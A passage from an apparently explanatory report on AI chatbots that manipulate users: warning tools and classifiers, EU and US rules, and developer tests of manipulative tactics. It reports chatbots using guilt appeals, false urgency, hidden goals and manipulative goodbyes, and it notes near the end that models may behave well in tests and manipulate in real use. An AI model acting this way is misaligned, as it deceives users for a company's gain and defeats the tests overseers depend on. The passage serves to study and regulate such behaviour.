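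Changes in belief also predict behaviour poorly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition. DISARM's 78% reduction in belief shift therefore does not mean that 78% fewer people would make a risky investment.

### From a single session to everyday use

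DISARM's tags were accurate because they came from the manipulative chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot had to plan which tactic and hidden aim to use, if any, and the interface took the tags from that plan. A dishonest company would not give users access to these plans.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. AI Watchdog's classifier did much better, probably because it only had to find five categories and the script called for obvious examples of each. Subtle manipulation is likely to be harder to detect.

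Even AI Watchdog would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. For people who got the dismissible alert, its classifier missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulative replies and raised 4.1 alerts on the other 18. Most of these alerts were probably false, because human readers found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly neutral replies they checked. If one reply in 100 were manipulative, the same error rates would give about nine correct alerts and 224 false ones for every 1,000 replies, so users would have good reason to start ignoring the alerts.

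Accurate warnings may also become less effective with repetition, as Smith and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr both acknowledge. Each trial measured the effects of a single session, in which the warning was new. Participants may also have taken the researchers' warning as a hint about how they should answer.

These trials do not show whether warnings make people leave, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, like Smith and colleagues, set a minimum length for the conversation. Outside a trial, some people might have closed the chat at once. After the two compulsory rounds, people who had read the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 compared with 3.0), perhaps because they wanted to argue.

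A tool that helps people argue with a manipulative chatbot could keep them using the chatbot. Smith and colleagues call this risk a "protective honeypot", in which the tool's warnings make it seem safe to continue. They recommend also giving users a clear way out, such as a different chatbot or a source that isn't AI.

The chatbots in these trials also tried harder to persuade people than an everyday assistant might. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot secretly argued against people's views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, those shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

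A warning would usually help little in such everyday conversations because there is usually little influence to remove. But the chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, whereas a shopping assistant can start steering customers as soon as they ask what to buy.

### Rules that inform users and rules that bind companies

The EU's AI Act restricts what companies may do, but it also has disclosure rules, which protect people only if they act on what they are told. One of these, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their trial in the week before it took effect, and their results suggest that such a notice does little to reduce a chatbot's influence on people who already know it is an AI.

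The notice may still help someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. It is unlikely to help the victim of a romance scam, because a criminal who uses AI to play an ideal partner will not follow the rule.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators also require disclosure of what a persuasive chatbot is trying to do. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how. Those rules do not cover chatbots. In the trial, the researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions and could quote them accurately. A company might give a misleading account of its chatbot's instructions, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

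Article 5 directly bans companies from using certain manipulative and deceptive techniques and from exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It can protect someone who doesn't notice the manipulation or has decided to keep using the system, much as a restriction on a bank account can protect a scam victim who still believes the scammer. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when a practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

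A chatbot that steers readers towards a suitable $7 book is unlikely to meet the condition of significant harm, and a companion app that keeps someone talking for another minute after a goodbye probably doesn't meet it either. Akbulut and colleagues warn that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, which a test of significant harm may miss.

New York State's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, requires reminders that the chatbot is not human, including at least every three hours during continued use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar reminder for users the company knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

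The reminders work only if users act on them, whereas companies are required to follow the procedures. Telling users that a companion is AI doesn't tell them that the company has an interest in keeping them there. The suggestion to take a break might help someone with weak self-control, but it comes only after three hours, and the audit of companion apps found manipulative goodbyes after only four exchanges.

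The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty digital fairness obligations for companies. The Act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

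The measures proposed for the EU Digital Fairness Act include a ban on dark patterns and rules on addictive design. If the final law covers conversations as well as buttons and menus, it could reach manipulation that falls short of the "significant harm" threshold in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. But Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it remains to be seen how well the proposal would protect consumers who deal with AI agents.

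### Developers' own tests and limits

Developers can prevent some manipulation before it reaches users. For example, Akbulut and colleagues at Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, looking for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. When they told the model to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it a hidden goal, did not tell it to manipulate, and ordered it not to deceive people, the figure was 8.8%.

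Yet the model was not significantly better at changing people's views on policy when instructed to manipulate them. Training a model to avoid guilt trips may therefore make it more honest without making it less influential. Results also varied by subject and country, with India differing most from the UK and the United States, so a reassuring result in one market may not apply to another.

AI companies address the risk of manipulation differently. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own framework, leaving it to be handled through its usage policies and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

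Researchers were able to set up manipulative assistants despite such limits. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promoted books when instructed to. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite pursued the harmful aims in the DISARM trial. A business that builds a shopping assistant on one of these models could write similar instructions, although the model developer's usage policies might forbid it.

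A comparison by outside researchers suggests that developers have some control over how manipulative their models are. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios and scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies. Four of the five most capable models it compared had the highest manipulation scores. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored lower despite similar general ability. The researchers suggest that its training or safety limits may explain the difference.

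But another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, played the user in every conversation and judged the results, and it may have been more lenient towards a model from the same company. DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour changed greatly with its instructions, so the business that deploys a model may influence how manipulative it is as much as the company that trained it does.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave well in a developer's test and manipulate people later. Warnings to users do not have this weakness. Bengio and colleagues also note that most of the industry's risk-management measures are voluntary, so a company can relax a limit that reduces its sales.
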